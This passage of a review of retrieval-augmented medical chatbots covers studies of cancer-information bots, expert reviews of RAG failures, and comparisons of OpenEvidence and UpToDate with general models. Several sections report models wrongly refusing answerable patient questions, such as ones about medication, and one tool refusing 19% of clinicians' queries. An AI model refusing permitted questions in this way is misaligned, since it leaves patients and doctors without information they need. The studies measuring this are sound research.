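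The model sorted each question into one of three groups. It answered factual questions with sentences from the website. For questions about lifestyle and self-care, it also quoted the website, but began with advice to consult a professional. It gave a fixed refusal to questions that were outside the website's scope or that called for a diagnosis or a specific treatment.

Of 109 test questions, the model refused all 26 that it should have. It also wrongly refused 8 of the 66 factual questions and 4 of the 17 about self-care, a false refusal rate of 14%. Many of the wrongly refused questions mentioned medication. One asked what to do about dizziness while taking ACE inhibitors, which are common heart drugs. A patient with that question needs an answer, and the team had classed it as one the website could answer.

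The middle group is useful because it gives developers an alternative to answering plainly or refusing. The model misclassified 23 factual questions but put 15 of them in this group, so the patient would still have received the information with a caution.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their system with one that used Google or no source. They scored its answers mainly by how closely the wording matched reference answers, and no clinician judged whether the answers were safe, so the study gives no hallucination rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated most of the test questions from the website's pages, which probably made them easier than the questions patients ask.

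The study does show that refusals depend on the prompt. When the team added worked examples to the prompt for writing answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo often refused, while GPT-4 Turbo answered most questions. In the Japanese study, by contrast, GPT-4 was the more cautious model. A developer therefore can't assume that one model is more cautious than another, and needs to measure false refusals again after changing the model or the prompt.

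### Adding to the source

A chatbot can avoid harmful errors and still add statements that its source does not contain. Feldman and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 11 models that developers can download and run themselves, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Given passages from UK government guidance, the best models answered about 99% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models wrote their own answers to 760 questions, at most 64% of any model's answers were faithful, meaning they added nothing to the official passage.

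This figure makes the models look worse than they were. Each model received up to 15 passages, but the model judge compared its answer with only one, so correct advice from another official page counted as an addition. The study also can't show how many additions were false. The judge's ratings of factual accuracy hardly agreed with those of two human reviewers, with kappas of 0.06 and 0.17.

Extra advice may still matter to a patient, since a statement that is correct for one group can be wrong for another. The reviewer in the Japanese study would have ignored most harmless additions, so the count of zero hallucinations does not mean that GPT-4's answers contained only information from the CIS pages.

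### From prototype to public service

Japan's National Cancer Center did not put the CIS chatbot straight into public use. Yamaki's *Building a Chatbot for Cancer Information and Exploring the Uses of Generative AI* (in Japanese) describes a separate three-year project there that used answer matching to avoid giving out false information. That project's chatbot compared each message with about 1,000 stored questions, mostly from telephone calls to the centre's advice line, and returned a link to a page on the CIS or a similar website.

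In the project's third year, 29 people being treated for breast cancer asked the chatbot 221 questions of their own. Although the chatbot could not invent information, researchers judged 52% of its replies inappropriate, with particular problems on tests, side effects and daily life. They judged 31% appropriate and another 15% appropriate but short of detail. The chatbot's design differs from RAG, so these figures are weak evidence of how the CIS chatbot would have performed. They do suggest that patients' own questions are much harder to answer than ones written from a website's pages.

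The centre has since developed a RAG prototype with the company michiteku. The prototype answers only from the CIS and michiteku's own articles, and links to its sources. Yamaki reports that the partners are considering launching it.

Some questions need local sources. In early 2026, the City of Yokohama (2026) advertised a generative AI service for cancer advice, which it called the first from a Japanese municipality. In the city's sample exchange, a 38-year-old who wants to continue treatment at home asks about financial help, and the service tells them about a Yokohama subsidy for patients under 40. A chatbot limited to a national website might have to decline that question, as the CIS chatbots declined the question about hospitals in Sapporo.

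Adding sources takes work, partly because many are hard for software to read. *Research Towards Providing Evidence-Based Cancer Information Nationwide* (Wakao, 2025, in Japanese) reports that 35 of 56 Japanese cancer guidelines on the web were PDF files. Wakao's team also ran a simple program that followed every link on a guideline's contents page. It reached guideline text through 105 of the 106 links for a lung cancer guide written for patients, but through none of the 71 links for a breast cancer guideline.

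Updating the source is even slower, taking staff about eight months for a CIS page such as the one on pancreatic cancer. When Yamaki's team had ChatGPT draft the update, the work took two days, but the draft contained clear errors and some passages too technical for the public. The team then asked it only to list what had changed between the old and new stomach cancer guidelines. This took about an hour instead of three weeks, but the accuracy of the comparisons varied and the team was still checking them.

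## Where retrieval fails: an expert test of each step

Giving a model medical texts to read can also make its answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) put 200 medical questions to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, with and without RAG. With RAG, both models made slightly more false statements and left out slightly more of what a good answer needed. Eighteen doctors and medical trainees checked each step between the question and the answer, and their 80,502 judgements show where useful evidence was lost.

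### How the experts checked each step

Half the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were practice questions for US medical licensing exams. Each question had a reference answer broken into must-have statements, the facts a complete answer has to include. The statements totaled 1,925, nearly ten per question. Human reviewers had already identified them for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o identified them for the exam questions.

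The collection was far larger than a national cancer website, with about 30 million passages from Wikipedia, 24 million articles from PubMed (a database of biomedical research) and just over a million passages from textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. Guidelines made up little more than 1% of the total. For each question, the embedding model MedCPT retrieved the 16 passages whose vectors were closest to the question's.

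A passage counted as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement, so a page about the right disease could still count as irrelevant. Suppose a question has nine must-have statements. Four of the 16 passages are relevant, and together they support three of the nine statements. The model cites five of the passages, two of them relevant. Then

retrieval precision = relevant passages ÷ passages retrieved = 4 ÷ 16 = 25%

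statement coverage = must-have statements supported ÷ all must-have statements = 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 33%

selection precision = relevant passages cited ÷ passages cited = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

selection recall = relevant passages cited ÷ relevant passages retrieved = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Statement coverage measures what the search found, not how many questions a system answers. The numbers in this example are close to GPT-4o's averages in the study.

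### How much evidence reached the answer

Most of the loss happened in the search.

| | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Must-have statements supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |

The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam questions. Exam questions describe a patient's history, symptoms and test results at length, and a search can easily match a passage to a detail that doesn't matter.

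The models then chose poorly from what the search had found. GPT-4o's selection precision was 41% and its recall 49%. Llama's precision was similar, at 43%, but its recall was only 27.5%. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, though they did better than random selection, which would have given a precision of about 22%. By this stage, the share of must-have statements backed by cited evidence had fallen from 33% to roughly a quarter.

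The prompt also allowed references from outside the 16 passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The team could not find 13% of GPT-4o's outside references online, or 77% of Llama's. Supplying real documents therefore did not stop Llama, the smaller model, from making up references.

Nine of the experts, all residents or fellows (doctors in specialist training), judged the answers themselves.

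| Change with RAG, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Without RAG, 68% of GPT-4o's answers and 39.5% of Llama's contained no false statements. Answers averaged about 20 statements, so a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of true statements means roughly one more false statement in every three answers.

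These differences are small for a study of this size. Six points is 12 answers out of 200. If RAG had spoiled 30 answers and repaired 18, for example, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The study is better evidence that RAG failed to help than that it did harm.

### From a bad search to a bad answer

One patient asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, a DC Comics character, and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then wrote about the fictional character instead of disregarding the irrelevant passages, and never answered the medical question.

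Other errors were harder to spot. Both models were asked how long "this year's flu" usually lasts. Without retrieval, they correctly described how long a person stays ill. With RAG, they described the length of the flu season, because the retrieved passages covered trends across whole populations.

A third patient asked for the safest single dose of Advil (ibuprofen). GPT-4o with RAG gave 400 mg as the safest dose. Several of the retrieved studies used 400 mg as a standard adult dose, but they did not show that it was the safest.

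In another case, GPT-4o without RAG judged a level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin to be normal. With RAG, it called the level abnormal after retrieving a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL. The normal range for prolactin, like those for the liver tests in Google's summaries, depends on the patient and the laboratory.

### Why an irrelevant passage can change an answer

Everything in the prompt affects the probability of each token, so a passage that mentions 25 ng/mL makes the model more likely to use that figure in its answer, whether or not the passage applies to the patient. The model has no separate step that removes bad passages before it starts writing.

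In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how strongly passages influence models' answers. They gave six models 1,294 questions, including 249 on drug doses, each with a passage containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the passage. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the passage, it switched to the passage's wrong answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

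Plausible errors were more persuasive than absurd ones. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in agitated adults, the reference answer was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o repeated the passage's figure when it was 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the passage gave 300 mg.

Extra passages also made a difference when the right one was present.

| Correct answers on drug doses | No passage | One correct passage | Correct passage plus four others |
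|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 82.7% | 71.9% |

One correct passage helped a lot, but adding four more reduced the gain. Across all subjects, however, the extra passages made GPT-4o less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the altered passage (38% of the time, down from 58%).

Irrelevant text can mislead a model even when it doesn't contradict the answer. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of exam questions. In a question about a boy with a urinary infection, the sentence was a joke about a novel with a plot as twisted as "a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o treated the joke as a clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that this virus doesn't usually cause such infections. The added sentences cut the models' accuracy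 by up to 17.9%.

The team then added extracts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, to the original questions. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 10.3% fall to a 1.9% rise, and most models did worse. Models that lost more accuracy with the jokes also tended to lose more with the textbook, but the link was weak, explaining less than a fifth of the variation. Distraction is therefore probably only part of why retrieval can fail.

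Stronger models were less affected by the irrelevant sentences. Proprietary models lost about 4% of their accuracy, and open models about 10%. But the problem persists in small models. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models. They wrote distracting sentences aimed at particular wrong options and kept the one that most misled a reference model. Accuracy fell by 19 to 32 points. This is a worst case, since ordinary notes are not written to mislead.

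When the team told three models, two of them from this group, to ignore irrelevant information, their accuracy on these questions changed by half a point at most. In one example, Llama's written reasoning called a remark about a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring, then still used it to choose "teardrop cells". Hong and colleagues had more success with software that blocks the model from reading a sentence if that sentence strongly affects the answer but doesn't fit the rest of the case. This recovered 17 to 23 points of accuracy, but lowered accuracy by about two points on questions without a distraction. The software needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a hospital renting a closed model could not add it.

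In the Yale study, the effect of missing evidence was clearest in what the answers left out.

| Must-have statements included in the answer | GPT-4o, without → with RAG | Llama, without → with RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Evidence retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| No evidence retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

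When the search found nothing on a fact, the models became more likely to omit it, even though they had often included it without RAG. For Llama, the gain in the first row and the loss in the last are almost equal. If those effects stayed the same, RAG would make its answers more complete only once the search found evidence that the model then cited for about half of the must-have statements, compared with the actual share of roughly a quarter.

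Both models also made false statements more often when they cited irrelevant passages. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were true, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Some of this gap may arise because the models make more errors on harder subjects, where good passages are also harder to find.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

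Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, a second copy of Llama read each passage and discarded those it judged irrelevant. Llama did this badly without special training, as did GPT-4o, which kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The team then trained Llama on 3,200 of the experts' judgements. The trained filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

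In the other repair, the model first drafted an answer with its reasoning, and the system searched with that draft instead of the question. For the poison ivy question, a draft would probably mention a rash and urushiol, the plant's oil, and those words are unlikely to bring up a comic book. On MedQA questions, searching with drafts raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, although the team used its own filter, not the experts, to judge relevance. A draft with the wrong diagnosis could also lead the search to passages about the wrong disease.

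The team tested the repairs on up to 500 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests. Two of these, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, are general exams, and the team used only their medical questions. MedMCQA comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, and MedXpertQA contains specialist questions on which experts score only about 42%.

| Test | Llama alone | Ordinary RAG, 32 passages | RAG with both repairs, 32 passages | Largest gain over no RAG, Llama | Largest gain over no RAG, GPT-4o |
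|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% | 9.0 points | None |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% | 6.2 points | None |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 1.1 points | None |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 12.0 points | 3.4 points |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |

The repairs account for only about three points of the headline 12-point gain on MedMCQA, because ordinary RAG with 32 passages had already added nine. They made a larger difference on MedQA, turning a loss of nearly four points into a gain of almost seven. The largest gains are also somewhat overstated, because the team tested six passage counts, from 1 to 32, and reported the best result.

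GPT-4o gained only on the two tests where its initial scores were lowest. It already scored 92% on MedQA and 93% on MMLU without help. All these figures measure whether a model picked the right option, and the experts did not check whether the repairs made full written answers more accurate or complete.

*Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar system from other developers, which also fetches 16 passages. In early trials the raw passages distracted the model, so the developers added a step that condenses them into five to eight points of evidence. They also left out Wikipedia because it had added noise without improving accuracy.

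### Searching one region of a knowledge graph

Besides filtering out bad evidence after a search, a system can restrict where it searches. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triplet of two things and the link between them, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". A search of the whole graph can lead from a drug to a gene to an unrelated disease, so ReGraM builds a small region of the graph for each question and reasons inside it.

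1. A language model assigns the question to one of five fields, such as drugs or genes, and splits it into at most three smaller questions.
2. Software finds the medical terms in each smaller question and collects the triplets that contain them.
3. It scores each triplet and keeps the best 15.
4. The model answers from those triplets. If there are too few, it can propose more, which a trained checker accepts or rejects. If there are none, it falls back on its training.

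The score rewards relevance and penalises repetition:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the question × weight − 0.3 × similarity to the closest triplet already chosen

The weight ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on how useful that kind of link is in the question's field. Suppose two triplets each have a similarity of 0.8 to a question about a drug, and neither resembles one already chosen. A treatment link with a weight of 1.5 scores 0.84, while a vague association with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.28.

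Lee and colleagues compared ReGraM with KGARevion, an earlier system that uses the same graph and the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tests, ReGraM's accuracy was 54.2% on multiple-choice questions and 36.0% on short written answers, compared with 46.2% and 31.5% for KGARevion. A model judge also scored the written answers for inconsistency, and ReGraM's score was 42.9% lower.

The paper's abstract describes that last figure as a reduction in hallucination rate, but on MedHallu, a direct test of hallucination, ReGraM hallucinated in 89% of its answers and KGARevion in 90%. ReGraM also did slightly worse on questions whose correct answer was "none of the above", apparently because it tended to choose a plausible option from its region instead of rejecting them all. On PubMedQA, a test built from research abstracts, its accuracy on written answers dropped by nearly nine points,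 and the graph held little evidence for those questions.

Lee and colleagues also did not compare ReGraM with Llama alone. ReGraM scored 54.4% on multiple-choice MedQA questions, whereas Llama-3.1-8B without any retrieval scored 67.2% in the Yale study and 61.7% in the tests by Hong and colleagues. The prompts and samples differed, but the graph may well have made the model worse, with ReGraM only limiting the damage. When Lee and colleagues removed the weights for each field, ReGraM's multiple-choice score on MedQA rose by two points, but its written-answer score fell from 51% to 3%. A drop that large looks more like a software fault than the loss of useful evidence.

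### Newer tests and repeated searches

The Yale experts judged two models from 2024 and passages from a single retriever. The team also tried two other retrievers with Llama on the multiple-choice tests, but no retriever was best on every test, so changing the retriever alone would probably not have fixed the poor results.

The experts also agreed more about whether a passage supported a statement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76) than about whether a statement in an answer was true (0.51). The same doctor judged all four answers to a question, so a doctor's strictness would have affected the answers with and without RAG alike. Random disagreement could still hide or exaggerate a difference of one or two points. The evidence that most passages were irrelevant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that RAG reduced accuracy.

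*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. It tested five open models on ten sets of questions, using four retrieval methods and four collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, much less than the choice of model did. The clearest gain came when models searched PubMed to answer questions written from PubMed papers.

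Passages from Yahoo Answers did about as well as textbooks. This is weak evidence that source quality hardly matters, because the team scored written answers mainly on how closely their wording matched a reference, and a wrong dose would barely affect that score. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.8% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the collection. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of half a point.

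Two studies from April 2026 tested retrieval from textbooks, with different results. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no significant gain from retrieval for two very small models, whereas switching from the general model to the medical one added 6.8 points. One possible explanation in the paper is that exam questions mostly require a doctor to combine findings, which a passage can't do for the model. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a significant gain on MedQA. Its best version rewrote the question and used a second model to re-rank the passages, similar to the fixes in the Yale study.

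Newer systems often search several times. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, had a small model write several answers to each question. If the answers conflicted, the model used the disagreement to form new searches, read the results and tried again until the answers agreed. Across seven tests, the system's average accuracy was 6.8 points higher than that of the model alone. The system was also more accurate than taking the most common of several answers, a method that can raise accuracy without any search.

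A second search can use what the first one found. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) describes a model that searches patients' records. In one case, its first search returned records of a blood thinner and an order for a scan. It then fetched the scan report, found a large bleed in the brain and chose a drug to reverse the blood thinner. A version that had to run all its searches at once never fetched the report and chose the blood thinner, which would have been dangerous. Over two sets of questions, repeated searching raised the F1 score by 1.4 to 6.1 points.

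Repeated steps can also introduce errors. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), models working in many steps did worse on questions whose evidence was in one part of a patient's record, even when they received all the evidence at the start. Searching several times is most useful when the answer must be pieced together. Both studies used patients' records, so their results may not apply to searches of medical literature.

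None of these studies repeats the Yale team's step-by-step expert review with a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would probably ignore a retrieved passage about a comic-book character, but it might still accept a prolactin range meant for a different patient, because nothing in the passage itself would look wrong.

### Why chatbots with a single source can still do well

The Yale results are consistent with those of the Japanese cancer chatbots, which made few or no recorded errors when they used one vetted website. The website's staff had removed most of what could mislead a model, and a search of its pages can't return an entry about a film or a comic. The Yale collection had 55 million entries, more than half of them from Wikipedia. It contained far more correct information than the website, but also far more passages that resembled a question without answering it.

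The Japanese team also took its answerable questions from the website's own pages, whereas the Yale questions came from patients and exam writers who had never seen the collection. In the Yale study, statement coverage was higher for the patients' questions than for the exam questions, which suggests that retrieval works better for short, direct questions than for long case histories.

Permission to decline may matter even more. Unlike the Japanese prompt, the Yale prompt asked for all the essential information, allowed outside references and did not mention declining. Yet 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. A system that declined exactly those questions would have had 69% coverage, and the patient would not have received the poison ivy answer.

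The Japanese reviewer also ignored most harmless errors, while in the Yale study a single false statement of any kind made an answer fail. Some of the cancer chatbots' clean answers might have failed by the Yale standard.

Finally, retrieval adds less when a model's training already covers the subject, as with the charities' material on gynaecological cancer. GPT-4o gained nothing from retrieval on MedQA, but one correct passage added 28 points on the drug doses in *ClashEval*.

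## OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against general-purpose models

In June 2026, two research teams compared commercial medical chatbots with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. In a study from NYU Langone Health, doctors rated answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude above those from OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In a study led by the University of California, San Francisco, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to all three general models on every measure.

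### The two products

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions using RAG and cites its sources. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, put OpenEvidence's collection at 35 million peer-reviewed publications in February 2025. The company has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals. It offers the service free to verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising, although it has recently begun signing contracts with hospitals.

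Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, 33.1% of the questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is less likely to notice a wrong answer. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the company.

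UpToDate Expert AI comes from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the reference work UpToDate. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI as drawing only on clinical sources. An individual subscription that included Expert AI cost about $699 a year in February 2026.

Neither company has published its product's design, underlying model or training methods, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of an answer's quality comes from the collection and how much from the model that writes it.

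Testing the products is also slow. Developers of general models sell access through an API, which lets software send hundreds of questions automatically. Medical AI companies usually don't offer researchers an API, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), so the NYU team typed in every question by hand. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, but not for multiple-choice tests. Wolters Kluwer also assesses each request.

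### The NYU study

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared the tools on 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's secure version of GPT while caring for patients. They also included Google's AI Overviews as a comparison on the clinicians' queries.

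| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, but Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by only three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but the three general models being tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the panel that graded the answers, including their own.

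The hospital queries are the best evidence in the study. The original version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), reported only the two public tests, using older general models. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected to the lack of any blinded rating by physicians. The team added the hospital queries in response and later agreed to treat them as its main evidence.

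Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these queries without knowing which system had written them. Three randomly assigned raters scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. OpenEvidence averaged 0.28 points lower than Claude, equivalent to scoring one point lower on roughly every fourth rating.

The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, lower than the 0.36 estimated earlier for HealthBench's physicians. But 89% to 95% of their scores were within one step of one another, and all 12 raters ranked the three general models above the two medical tools. The order of the two groups is therefore much more certain than the score of any one answer.

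OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The raters' written comments only partly support this. In comments on low-scoring answers, the team counted 13 complaints that OpenEvidence was disorganised, but also 15 about incomplete clinical content and 12 about missing safety information, which is a more serious fault than poor layout. The equivalent counts for GPT-5.2 were one, eight and four. The counts are rough because comments were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards.

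### Harm, hallucinations and refusals in the NYU study

The physicians also flagged answers that they considered harmful or hallucinated, and the six systems did not differ significantly on either. This doesn't show that they are equally safe, because the flags seem to have been very rare. Cochran's Q, the statistic used to compare the systems, was 5.00 for hallucinations and 4.00 for harm. It takes exactly these values if one of the 600 answers was flagged as hallucinated and two, from different systems, were flagged as harmful, although other patterns could produce the same values. A test of 100 queries could not reliably distinguish a system that hallucinates in 1% of its answers from one that does so in 3%.

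The physicians' agreement on hallucinations scored 0.95 on a version of kappa that equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so they agreed about 97.5% of the time. If hallucinations were as rare as they seem, nearly all of those agreements were that an answer contained none, which makes the score less impressive than it looks.

UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the hospital queries, Google's AI Overviews refused 6%, and the other systems, including OpenEvidence, refused 1% to 3%. OpenEvidence's low rate is surprising because Contrary Research describes it as giving no response when the research on a question is inconclusive. Either nearly all the queries had a settled answer, or OpenEvidence declines less often than that description suggests.

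The team presented refusals as a rough measure of how well each system handles uncertainty, but a refusal rate can't show whether the refusals were right. Clinicians had sent these queries to a general chatbot, and some of them may have been requests for things that a reference work doesn't contain.

How a study scores refusals can also change the ranking. Flamehaven's *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation*, a blog post on the study, reports that the averages exclude refusals. If so, UpToDate's 3.17 is the average for the answers it gave, and they were rated lowest of all. If each refusal had instead counted as a 1, an average of 3.17 would mean that its answers averaged about 3.68, level with the best general models.

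### The study of questions sent to OpenEvidence

The second study, the preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It did not test UpToDate.

OpenEvidence supplied 3,600 questions that US physicians sent it between 7 and 14 June 2026, 100 from each of 36 specialties. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. The study also included HealthBench questions, and physicians rated 187 of them.

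Each physician received questions from their own specialty. For every question, they saw answers from two of the four systems side by side, in the same format and without the systems' names. They chose the better answer, or called the two about equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability (how easy the answer is to check) and completeness. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 of the OpenEvidence questions.

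The main result is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

Suppose doctors compare system A with other systems ten times. They prefer A five times, prefer the other system twice, and rate the two equal three times. A's win difference is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 30 percentage points. A score of 100 would mean that A always won, and a score of 0 would mean that it won as often as it lost.

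The table gives the win differences for physicians who saw the answers without citations, which was the main analysis.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
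| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The win difference of 24.7 compares how often physicians rated each tool's answer as more accurate, not how often the answers were correct. Across ratings made with and without citations, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the other 40%. Many of the preferences were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better" or "much worse", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from 24.7 to 9.6.

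The study gives no error rate for any system. A physician might rate two answers as equal whether both were excellent or both contained the same wrong dose. The median comparison took 127 seconds, enough time to read two answers and form an opinion but not to check many facts against a guideline.

Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete. When GPT-5.5 gave the longer answer, its accuracy score was close to zero (+2.1). OpenEvidence scored +17.2 on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

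The physicians did not agree closely with one another. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near matches, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the measures and was only 0.09 on verifiability. All of these values are below 0.41, where moderate agreement starts by the convention mentioned earlier, although Feng and colleagues call the higher ones moderate to high. As in the NYU study, the averages are more reliable than the individual ratings.

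### Differences between the two studies

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100 sent to NYU's own GPT | 620 sent to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty |
| Method of rating | Each answer scored alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| Medical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
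| Date of the answers | September 2025 to February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Web search for general models | On | On |
| Citations | Not rated | Shown to a third of the physicians |
| Data collection | Research team | OpenEvidence |

Each team took its questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Doctors learn what a tool does well and choose their questions to suit it. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, questions collected from OpenEvidence or from a hospital's GPT will favour the kind of system they were sent to.

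Oermann suggested to Palmer that question length partly explained the difference, since NYU's doctors asked short questions and the ones sent to OpenEvidence were far longer. The published examples don't clearly support this. Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 OpenEvidence questions, and all are a sentence or less, such as one about what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

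The source of the questions cannot fully explain the different results, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on that benchmark. In Feng's study, it had the best accuracy score on HealthBench questions, at +14.1, although its lead was smaller than on questions from its own users. The studies also graded answers differently. NYU's panel of language models checked each answer against HealthBench's written criteria, while Feng's specialists chose whichever of two answers they thought better.

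Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs can give different results when most answers are good. If two answers are correct but only one names the trial behind its advice, a physician scoring them separately might give each a 4, while one comparing them would probably prefer the answer that names the trial. Pairwise comparison is better at revealing small differences, but it makes a small advantage look like a clear win. Neither method prevents style from influencing the result. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher outside both teams, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in overall ratings because they are more fluent and conversational.

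The NYU team collected the medical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025, but tested the general models in February 2026, after updating them to newer versions. This put the medical tools at a disadvantage on those two benchmarks. The hospital queries don't have this problem because the team sent them to every system in February.

OpenEvidence may also have improved by June. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested as a preview version in the first study, is the only general model in both studies. It scored well above OpenEvidence on the hospital queries in February but below it on accuracy in June, when physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 40.6% of the time. The studies used different questions and raters, so it is impossible to tell how much of this reversal came from changes to OpenEvidence.

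### Web search and citations

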